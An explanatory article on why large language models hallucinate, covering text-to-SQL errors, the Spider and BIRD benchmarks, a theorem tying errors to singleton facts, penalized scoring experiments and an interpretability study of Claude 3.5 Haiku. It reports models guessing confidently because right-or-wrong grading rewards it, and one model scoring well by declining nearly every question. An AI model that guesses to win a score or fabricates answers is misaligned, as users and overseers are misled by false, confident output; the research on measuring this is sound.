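# Hallucination in large language models: its causes, wrong database queries, and what fine-tuning and added data do to error rates

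## What hallucination is, and how a model comes to answer questions and write queries

In research on large language models, hallucination is output that is plausible and confidently stated but false, or that does not match the source it should be based on. A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, following statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. These models hallucinate both when they answer questions in chatbots and when companies use them to turn questions in ordinary language into database queries, a task called text-to-SQL.

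OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who was working on the subject with them. The chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. *Before Generation, Align it!* by Qu, Li and colleagues (2024) gives an example of a wrong database query. The question was about the race of the blue-haired male superheroes, and the model wrote a query that keeps only the rows in which gender equals 'M'. The database uses the word 'Male', so the query returns nothing.

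In both cases the output has the right form. The chatbot gave dates, and 'M' is a reasonable way for a database to record a man. But one particular fact was missing, and nothing in the output shows where a guess replaced it.

### Contradicting the prompt, contradicting the world

A prompt is the text a model receives, including the question. The model's output can conflict with that text or with the facts. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with summaries. If a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome, comparing the two texts is enough to catch the error. If a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the article may not mention rainforests, so a checker needs outside knowledge. Researchers call contradictions of the source "intrinsic"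 hallucinations and unsupported additions "extrinsic" ones.

A second pair of terms, faithfulness and factuality, makes nearly the same distinction. Faithfulness is agreement with the prompt, and factuality is agreement with the world. The two pairs do not correspond exactly. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a factual error may be intrinsic or extrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the faithfulness/factuality split confuses the source of an error (misreading the input or lacking the knowledge) with the test for it (consistency or correctness). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Augenstein and colleagues in separating hallucination from factuality. It counts an output as a hallucination when it fails to match the evidence the model was supposed to use, whether or not the output is true.

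The superhero query shows that the objection matters in practice, because the same error can have two causes that call for different remedies. If the prompt listed the stored values, including 'Male', then 'M' contradicts the prompt, and the model failed at the skill of reading it. If the prompt gave only the column names, the model had no way to find out how this database records gender, and the error came from missing knowledge.

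OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. A summary of a drug trial that omits a side effect may mislead readers badly, but it is not a hallucination under this definition if every sentence in it is true. Declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", is not a hallucination either. Researchers call this abstention, and for questions with a single right answer, OpenAI counts it separately from both accurate answers and errors.

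### From next-word prediction to a trained model

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is often a fragment of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives huge amounts of text, and training adjusts its weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. OpenAI points out that no statement in this text is labeled true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. It picks up truths only to the extent that people write them often enough to form a pattern. The result of this stage is called a base model. SQL, the standard language for database queries, is also text, and Qu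 and colleagues note that the training data contains a great deal of it. A base model therefore completes a gender filter in a query the same way it completes a sentence about someone's birthday, with whatever is likely to come next.

All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained further on example questions paired with the answers a developer wants, which adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable. The examples can teach a format or a manner of answering. They can also contain new facts, meaning facts the model could not state before.

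Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers. The model produces its own outputs, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a database query, the score can come from running it and checking the result. If a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer, training favors guessing.

### A query, clause by clause

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each column of a table holds one kind of information and each row describes one item, such as a loan. The schema is the list of the tables, their columns and the links between them. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, give a banking example: how many of the accounts with weekly issuance have a loan of under 200,000? With the table names written out in full, their query is:

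```
SELECT COUNT(loan.account_id)
FROM loan JOIN account ON loan.account_id = account.account_id
WHERE account.frequency = 'POPLATEK TYDNE' AND loan.amount < 200000
```

The SELECT line specifies what to return, here a count. COUNT is an aggregate, a function that turns many rows into one figure; SUM(loan.amount) in its place would return the total amount lent. The FROM line specifies which tables to use. Loans and accounts are in separate tables, so the join matches each loan to the account that has the same number. The WHERE line is the filter, the condition that rows must meet to be counted. The whole query counts the accounts whose frequency is weekly and whose loan is below 200,000.

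Everything here follows from the question and the schema except 'POPLATEK TYDNE', the Czech phrase that this database uses for weekly issuance. A model that lacks this information might well write 'weekly' instead. The query would still run and return a count of zero, which looks like an answer. This is called a silent error, where a query runs without an error message but returns a wrong result.

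A human specialist faces the same gap when writing a database query. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes how the specialist first works out what the question means, then finds the relevant tables, columns and stored values, and then writes the SQL. The survey's example is a question about customers who borrowed books on Labor Day in 2023. The holiday fell on 4 September in the United States and 1 May in China, and knowing SQL isn't enough to determine which date the user means.

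Omission also works differently in a query than in prose. If the banking query leaves out the condition on the loan amount, every remaining name and value is still real, but the query also counts the large loans, so the figure it returns can be wrong.

Researchers disagree about which wrong queries to call hallucinations. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a paper on Oracle databases, uses the term only for queries that refer to a table, column or function that does not exist or that the database system does not support. The database usually rejects such queries with an error message. In the paper's experiments, this happened to 97.6% of the queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote without grounding in the schema. Under this definition, the 'M' and 'weekly' queries would not count as hallucinations, because they refer only to real columns.

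*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) counts invented filter values and invented aggregation logic as hallucination. Qu and colleagues also count invented values, as well as logical faults such as joining a table that the question does not need. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSearch-SQL*, use the broadest definition, adding typing errors, ignored instructions and, for convenience, random variation between runs of the same prompt.

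Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, use the categories of Qu and colleagues but assign them by fixed rules that compare each query with the schema and with a correct query. They call the resulting labels "operational indicators" because no human expert has confirmed them. This caution is sensible, since a rule can detect an unnecessary join but not why the model wrote it. Hallucination rates from these papers therefore cannot be compared directly, and "wrong query" is the safer term when the cause is unknown.

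### Execution accuracy, Spider and BIRD

To score a model, a benchmark needs questions and an answer key. In text-to-SQL the key is a reference query for each question, the query that the benchmark treats as correct. The usual score is execution accuracy, which compares what the two queries return and ignores how they are written:

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

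Here N is the number of questions, V is the result of the reference query, and V̂ is the result of the model's query. The indicator function is 1 if the results are identical and 0 if they differ.

Execution accuracy can reject an answer that a user would probably accept. If the question is which player is the tallest and the reference query returns only the name, a model that returns the name and height scores zero. A wrong query can also pass by returning the right result by luck. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warned of this in *Spider*, which introduced the first of the two benchmarks that most of this research uses. If every weekly account in the bank happened to have a loan below 200,000, the query without that condition would pass. Execution accuracy also gives zero both to a query that crashes and to one that returns a false figure, although the user can see that something went wrong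 only when the query crashes.

Eleven Yale students spent about 1,000 hours writing Spider's questions and queries. Each question comes with a database and a reference query, and the databases in the test portion do not appear in the training portion, so a model cannot succeed by memorising one schema. Yu and colleagues wanted to test whether a system could build the structure of a query, so they deliberately removed most other difficulties. They left out questions that need outside knowledge and spelled out abbreviated column names (stu_id became "student id"). They also supplied a list of filter values, so the model only has to choose the right ones and put them in the right places. An error like writing 'M' instead of 'Male' can therefore hardly arise.

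BIRD, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, reintroduces these difficulties. Its databases are large, and their values are often untidy. Each question comes with a database, a reference query, files that describe the columns and their values, and a sentence of "external knowledge evidence", which might state that "center" appears in a basketball database as pos = C. The team reports that 70.1% of the questions depend on this kind of information about stored values. Two annotators independently wrote each reference query, and experts settled cases where the results differed, though the team acknowledges that a dataset this complex will still contain errors.

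| | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,181 | 12,751 |
| Databases | 200 | 95 |
| Subject domains | 138 | 37 |
| Average tables per database | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Average rows per database | about 2,000 | about 549,000 |
| Outside knowledge | excluded | one evidence sentence per question |

Liu and colleagues give different counts. They list 11,840 questions for Spider, which matches the original set plus 1,659 training questions that Yu and colleagues took from older datasets. Their count of 10,962 for BIRD equals the 9,428 training questions and 1,534 development questions that are public. The remaining 1,789 form a hidden test set. BIRD compares query results as sets, ignoring row order and duplicates. Li and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of the questions require a specific order, so ignoring order should let few wrong queries pass.

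### Three places to add knowledge

Suppose a bank wants a model to use 'POPLATEK TYDNE' correctly. The phrase and its meaning could be in the pretraining data, the text the model first learned from, if that text included the bank's documentation. The bank could also fine-tune an existing model on pairs of questions and queries that use the phrase, which changes the model's weights. Or it could leave the weights unchanged and add a sentence to the prompt explaining that the database records weekly issuance as 'POPLATEK TYDNE'. A retrieval system automates this last method by searching for relevant text when a question arrives and adding it to the prompt.

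Pretraining and fine-tuning store knowledge in the model's weights, where it is available for every question but hard to inspect or correct. A person can easily read a sentence in the prompt, but the model can use it only for that question. Liu and colleagues recommend further pretraining only to those with massive amounts of related data, fine-tuning to those with many labelled examples, and prompting to those with few or none.

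Li and colleagues tested how much extra information in the prompt helps by running the same models with and without BIRD's evidence sentences. On the hidden test set, the evidence raised the execution accuracy of GPT-4, then the strongest model they tried, from 34.88% to 54.89%. People gained about as much, going from 72.37% to 92.96%, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from missing information that nobody could have worked out from the question and the schema. T5-3B, a much smaller model fine-tuned on BIRD's training questions, went from 11.17% to 24.05%. The gap between T5-3B and GPT-4 doesn't show how well fine-tuning works, because the two models differ greatly in size. The evidence sentences are unusually good prompts because annotators recorded them for the exact query that each question required, and a working company has no annotator to do this.

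Even so, GPT-4 got 45% of the questions wrong when given the evidence. The evidence itself caused some errors in the same study. For example, ChatGPT copied the formula DIVIDE(SUM(spent), COUNT(spent)) from a prompt into its query, although SQL uses a slash for division.

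## An obscure birthday: why a model guesses when it does not know

On 11 May 2025, researchers sent DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time, the same prompt three times: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, but the model gave three different wrong dates, 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The researchers also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his dissertation. Each model gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and two gave the wrong university, one naming Harvard and the other MIT instead of Carnegie Mellon.

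Kalai worked on this at OpenAI with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, and with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. In a September 2025 paper, they argue that pretraining makes false statements statistically likely, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Nature published a version the following April, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which kept the mathematics and added experiments on newer models. The argument about grading is a claim about incentives, and the evidence for it is less direct than for the argument about pretraining, which is a theorem.

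### Using a base model as a classifier

A base model would make no errors if it answered everything with "I don't know" or only recited random passages from an error-free corpus. But pretraining rewards a model for matching the overall distribution of text, and both of these strategies do that badly. The proof therefore has to show that matching the distribution leads to errors, even if every sentence in the training data is true.

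It does this by comparing writing with the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid or an error, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid. Every plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors, and the training text comes only from V. Half the test examples are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn evenly from E.

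Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. For any base model,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
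- err_iiv is the share of the test pile that the rule labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|. A is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, p̂(A) is how often the model writes a statement from A, and p(A) is how often the training text contains one.

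The proof starts with the errors that the rule wrongly accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much and accounts for the factor of 2 on these mistakes. The rule also wrongly rejects some valid statements. Twice their share of the pile equals the share of training text that falls below the threshold, and the model writes statements below the threshold equally often, to within δ. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the model's output below the threshold must be errors.

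A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training data says nothing about the birthdays of a certain group of people, so the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of them. Every statement then falls just below the threshold, and the rule labels them all invalid. This is wrong for the valid half, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

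Spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns. A good model separates "Greetings" from "Greatings" almost perfectly, so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound sets no minimum rate of spelling errors. This fits the observation that language models rarely misspell words but often get dates wrong.

The bound is useful only if δ is small after pretraining. Pretraining minimises a loss called cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurred. If we multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by a factor s, and rescale so that all probabilities add up to 1, then at s = 1 the loss changes with s at the rate p̂(A) − p(A). The absolute value of this rate is δ. If the model writes statements from A too often, a slightly smaller s lowers the loss, and if it writes them too rarely, a slightly larger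 s does. Training that can make this simple adjustment therefore tends to push δ towards zero.

This is a weak form of calibration, the match between confidence and correctness. OpenAI compares it to requiring only that a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain match the share of rainy days. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability would meet this standard. Base models also do well on stricter tests. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. The paper contrasts this with post-trained models, which are no longer trained only to minimise cross-entropy.

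### Facts that appear only once

The bound gives a number for one kind of fact, which the paper calls arbitrary facts. With these, the right answer is random and the answers to other questions give no clue to it, so knowing a million other birthdays doesn't help with Kalai's.

The number comes from an old estimator by Alan Turing. The share of examples in a sample that occur exactly once, called the singleton rate, estimates the chance that the next example will be new. If we remove one example from the sample at random, it is new to the rest exactly when it occurred only once, so the singleton rate is the chance of removing such an example.

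Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. A hundred well-known people account for eight statements each, and another 200 people have one each. The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If later questions follow the same distribution as the corpus, about 20% of them will concern people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't contain. A model that guesses on these is right once in 365 times, so it gets just under 20% of all the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

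The errors in the example fall on people who are missing from the data altogether. The people who appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing. The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people, so it is 20% even though two thirds of the people in the example (200 of 300) appear once.

The exact theorem has correction terms. With N training examples and a singleton rate sr, it holds with at least 99% probability that

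$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, 364 for a birthday. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right date and "I don't know". The terms subtracted from sr matter for small samples. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least about 7.7% with a million examples and at least about 18% with a hundred million. The paper also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate of roughly sr, so for large samples the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach is about 20%.

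In an earlier version of this result, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala showed that a language model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions, but they did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". Their lower bound on the hallucination rate is roughly the probability of facts missing from the corpus, minus an error term that grows with the size of the corpus. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that without an added assumption about how the probabilities behave, the error term eventually becomes as large as the probability of missing facts, and the theorem no longer rules out a calibrated model that makes no errors. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because its corrections shrink or stay fixed as the corpus grows.

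The singleton rate fits real models better for some kinds of fact than for others. Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns, which they describe as largely confirming the link between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration. But they note a case that is harder to explain. Authors advertise their publications, so a typical book or article title appears on a web page, on a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' references. Titles should therefore have a low singleton rate, yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

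This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may well be right, but it means a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee that a model will get a fact correct.

Some errors don't come from missing knowledge, so adding facts to the training data would not prevent them. OpenAI's team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The team attributes the errors to a poor model of the task. These systems process DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count.

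Database queries contain both kinds of error. The filter value 'POPLATEK TYDNE' is an arbitrary fact like a birthday, and a company's internal codes may not appear in the public text that models learn from. A wrong formula for an average is more like miscounting letters. The ambiguous Labor Day question fits neither kind. The paper explicitly excludes such cases by defining errors using only the prompt and the response, not the user's unstated intent.

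### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI argues that language models do not have to hallucinate. Its counterexample is a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers connected to a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Several researchers and journalists had concluded that language models will always hallucinate, as the title of the 2023 paper suggests.

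The bound accounts for this system through δ. Suppose 90% of the birthday questions in the training text get an answer and 10% get "I don't know". A model that always declines says "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9. The rule from the classification task accepts only "I don't know" and rejects all the true dates, so 2·err_iiv is also 0.9. The two terms cancel, and the bound requires no errors. A model therefore can't be both calibrated and free of errors on facts that nobody can infer.

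The paper calls hallucinations "inevitable only for base models". This is slightly too strong, since a base model that always declined to answer would make no errors, though it would be a very bad base model. The accurate claim is that hallucination is unavoidable for a base model that is calibrated and faces facts it cannot learn.

The same reasoning shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't eliminate hallucination. A model that matches its training text declines to answer about as often as the people who wrote that text. But those people declined when they lacked a fact themselves, which has little to do with which facts the model lacks.

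Declining to answer also limits what a model can do. OpenAI cites proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A system limited to a database and a calculator avoids errors, but it is of very little use.

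These theorems don't imply that a chatbot must guess at a birthday. Post-training can leave a model uncalibrated, and Kalai and colleagues say that it should. So there must be another explanation for why finished products still make such guesses.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Their explanation is that models guess because they are always graded as if taking an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while declining to answer scores zero. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would gain about 27 points and lose none for its roughly 9,973 wrong answers.

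The paper proves that, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer, declining is never the best response under this kind of grading, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right. This also applies to a model that can search the web, because when the search doesn't find the answer, guessing still has a higher expected score than declining.

To see how common such grading is, the team examined ten influential benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for declining to answer. In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* quotes its instructions, under which a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply containing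 hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Guessing may therefore score higher than declining even on WildBench. Execution accuracy rewards guessing too, since a model that declines to write a query scores no better than one that writes a wrong query.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, and give 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

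$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q - t}{1 - t}$$

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points and the expected score is 4q − 3. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds; the Nature version has 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering at t = 0.75 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | −2.99 | decline |
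| 50% | −1.00 | decline |
| 75% | 0.00 | no difference |
| 90% | 0.60 | answer |

Giving 75% credit for declining and zero for a wrong answer produces the same incentives. Penalties like this are old, and several national exams have used them. The team adds that the rule should appear in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and that the field should apply it to the main benchmarks instead of building separate hallucination tests that few people look at. They call a question that includes its scoring rule an open rubric.

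### Two OpenAI models on the same test

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The methods section of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a new run in which the team also told the models that only right answers count and that they should guess if unsure.

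| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| New run, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| New run, scoring not stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| New run, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| New run, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

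When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy. It answered an additional 62% or so of the test questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points. Fewer than one in ten of these added answers were right, which suggests that it had mostly declined questions it didn't know the answer to.

With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51 on the 2025 figures. A model that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero, so the penalized score is useful only when the model also gets enough questions right.

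The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. It doesn't show that accuracy grading caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in much more than how their developers graded them. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but contribute indirectly, because developers build and select models for high scores. That is plausible, but testing it would require training the same model under different scoring rules. The later section on training a model to decline covers such experiments.

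### Stating the penalty in the question

The Nature team ran a more controlled test of whether accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a fix. In this fix, the model answers each question twice and declines if its answers disagree. The team tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with questions from SimpleQA. Each cell below gives the score without the fix and then with it.

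| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Right minus wrong, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Right minus wrong, told of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

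The fix cut every model's errors but made every model look worse under ordinary accuracy grading. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that most users would want. When the question included the scoring rule, the fix helped every model at every penalty.

The third column of scores is weaker evidence for the fix than it looks, because its small gains come from a different procedure. The fix as described can't work when the instructions forbid the model from declining to answer, so the team replaced it with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers.

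The last column also shows how the models respond to a stated penalty. Mentioning a one-point penalty raised Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22 without any fix, so the model could hold back when given a reason to. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question, even though the question included the penalty. Stating the penalty does not by itself give a model an accurate sense of when it is likely to be right.

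Kalai and colleagues concede that the old format, which doesn't state the stakes, is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. It can also measure whether a model infers the stakes, for instance by being more careful about the capacity of an elevator than about an acronym. The researchers also admit that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess…".

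### Error rates of 2026 models

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest, and the best independent figures for current ones come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson, William Keating and colleagues, introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses, to measure whether a model declines when it does not know the answer. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0. This is the penalty rule at t = 0.5, and the net score runs from −100 to 100.

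Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines unusually as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not how often its answers are false. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that achieved it by declining nearly every question.

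Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models had more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13. By April 2026 the best score was 33, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 44. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so scores from the new version 1.1 can't be compared directly with these.

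Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the new version with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46, although it has the highest accuracy. The shares of wrong answers in the table below are calculated from the published figures, assuming that partial answers count as zero. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results on the older questions.

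| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong as a share of all not right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (old version) | 57% | about 37% | about 6% | about 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Out of every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about nine more right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Fable does better if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon does better once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has an even lower hallucination rate of 4%.

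These questions are hard, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs in everyday use. But they do show that a model near the top of the field can decline most of the questions it can't answer and still get more than half of a difficult test right. The guessing in GPT-5.5 was therefore not a necessary side effect of its knowledge. OpenAI made the related point that recognizing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. In its example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to judge how likely its answer is to be correct.

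### Whether benchmarks have changed their grading

Some evaluations now penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention a recent "net score" of the same kind, +1 for right and −1 for wrong, citing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. More importantly, as of September 2026 Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience among the ten tests in version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, which combines them into one headline figure. Models therefore lost points for wrong guesses in a ranking that people look at, which is close to what the OpenAI team asked for. But the same index included Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for declining to answer.

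Changes to existing tests are more informative than new tests, because the team's complaint was about the established ones. One example is Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark by the firm Harvey, in which models draft memos and other documents from case files. Under version 1.1, Artificial Analysis checks each document against its sources and gives no credit to one that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. A model therefore no longer gains by padding a good memo with guesses. But a fabricated memo and a missing one both score zero, so a model with no idea how to do the task still loses nothing by making something up.

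## Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku: how a model treats an unknown name as known

Grading that rewards guessing may explain why finished models guess, but not why the same model declines one question and invents an answer to the next. Interpretability researchers look for the reason in the calculations between the prompt and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. In their account, the model declines by default, but a familiar name turns the default off. The model can then give a false answer if the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact.

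### Features and interventions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, the layers read and add to a long list of numbers, called activations. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and units called neurons process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

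$$x \;\approx\; b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

Here x is the list of activations at one token, b is a constant and d_j is the fixed direction of feature j. The number a_j measures how active the feature is, and for most features it is zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. A feature that is active on famous names but not invented ones might be labeled "known entity". This label describes a correlation, so the feature may have no effect on the output.

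To test whether the feature affects the output, researchers change the feature while the model runs. Raising a_j adds more of the direction d_j to the activations, which they call steering, and lowering a_j removes some of it. If the output changes as expected from the label, the feature can at least influence the output.

Anthropic's team used a replacement model, a variant of Claude in which 30 million features replace the neurons. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features raise or lower one another's activity to produce a particular output token. Because each graph describes the replacement model and only approximates Claude, the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

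### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

When the team gave Claude the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "pickleball", as a base model might. In the chat format, the team asked, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Claude apologized and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sports promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active on chat prompts in general, so they promote declining before the model has processed anything about Batkin. "Unknown name" features add to this effect and also seem to be on by default, because their input comes from the pieces of the name and from a general feature for first names.

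When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Claude answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

The team then asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude declined to name one.

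Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. The interventions mostly fit the idea that these features decide between answering and declining:

| Question | Normal response | Change to the features | Response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | declines | "known answer" and "known entity" raised | a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
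| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "known answer" lowered | sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "unknown name" raised | no refusal |
| A paper by Batson | declines | "known answer" raised | a hallucinated answer |
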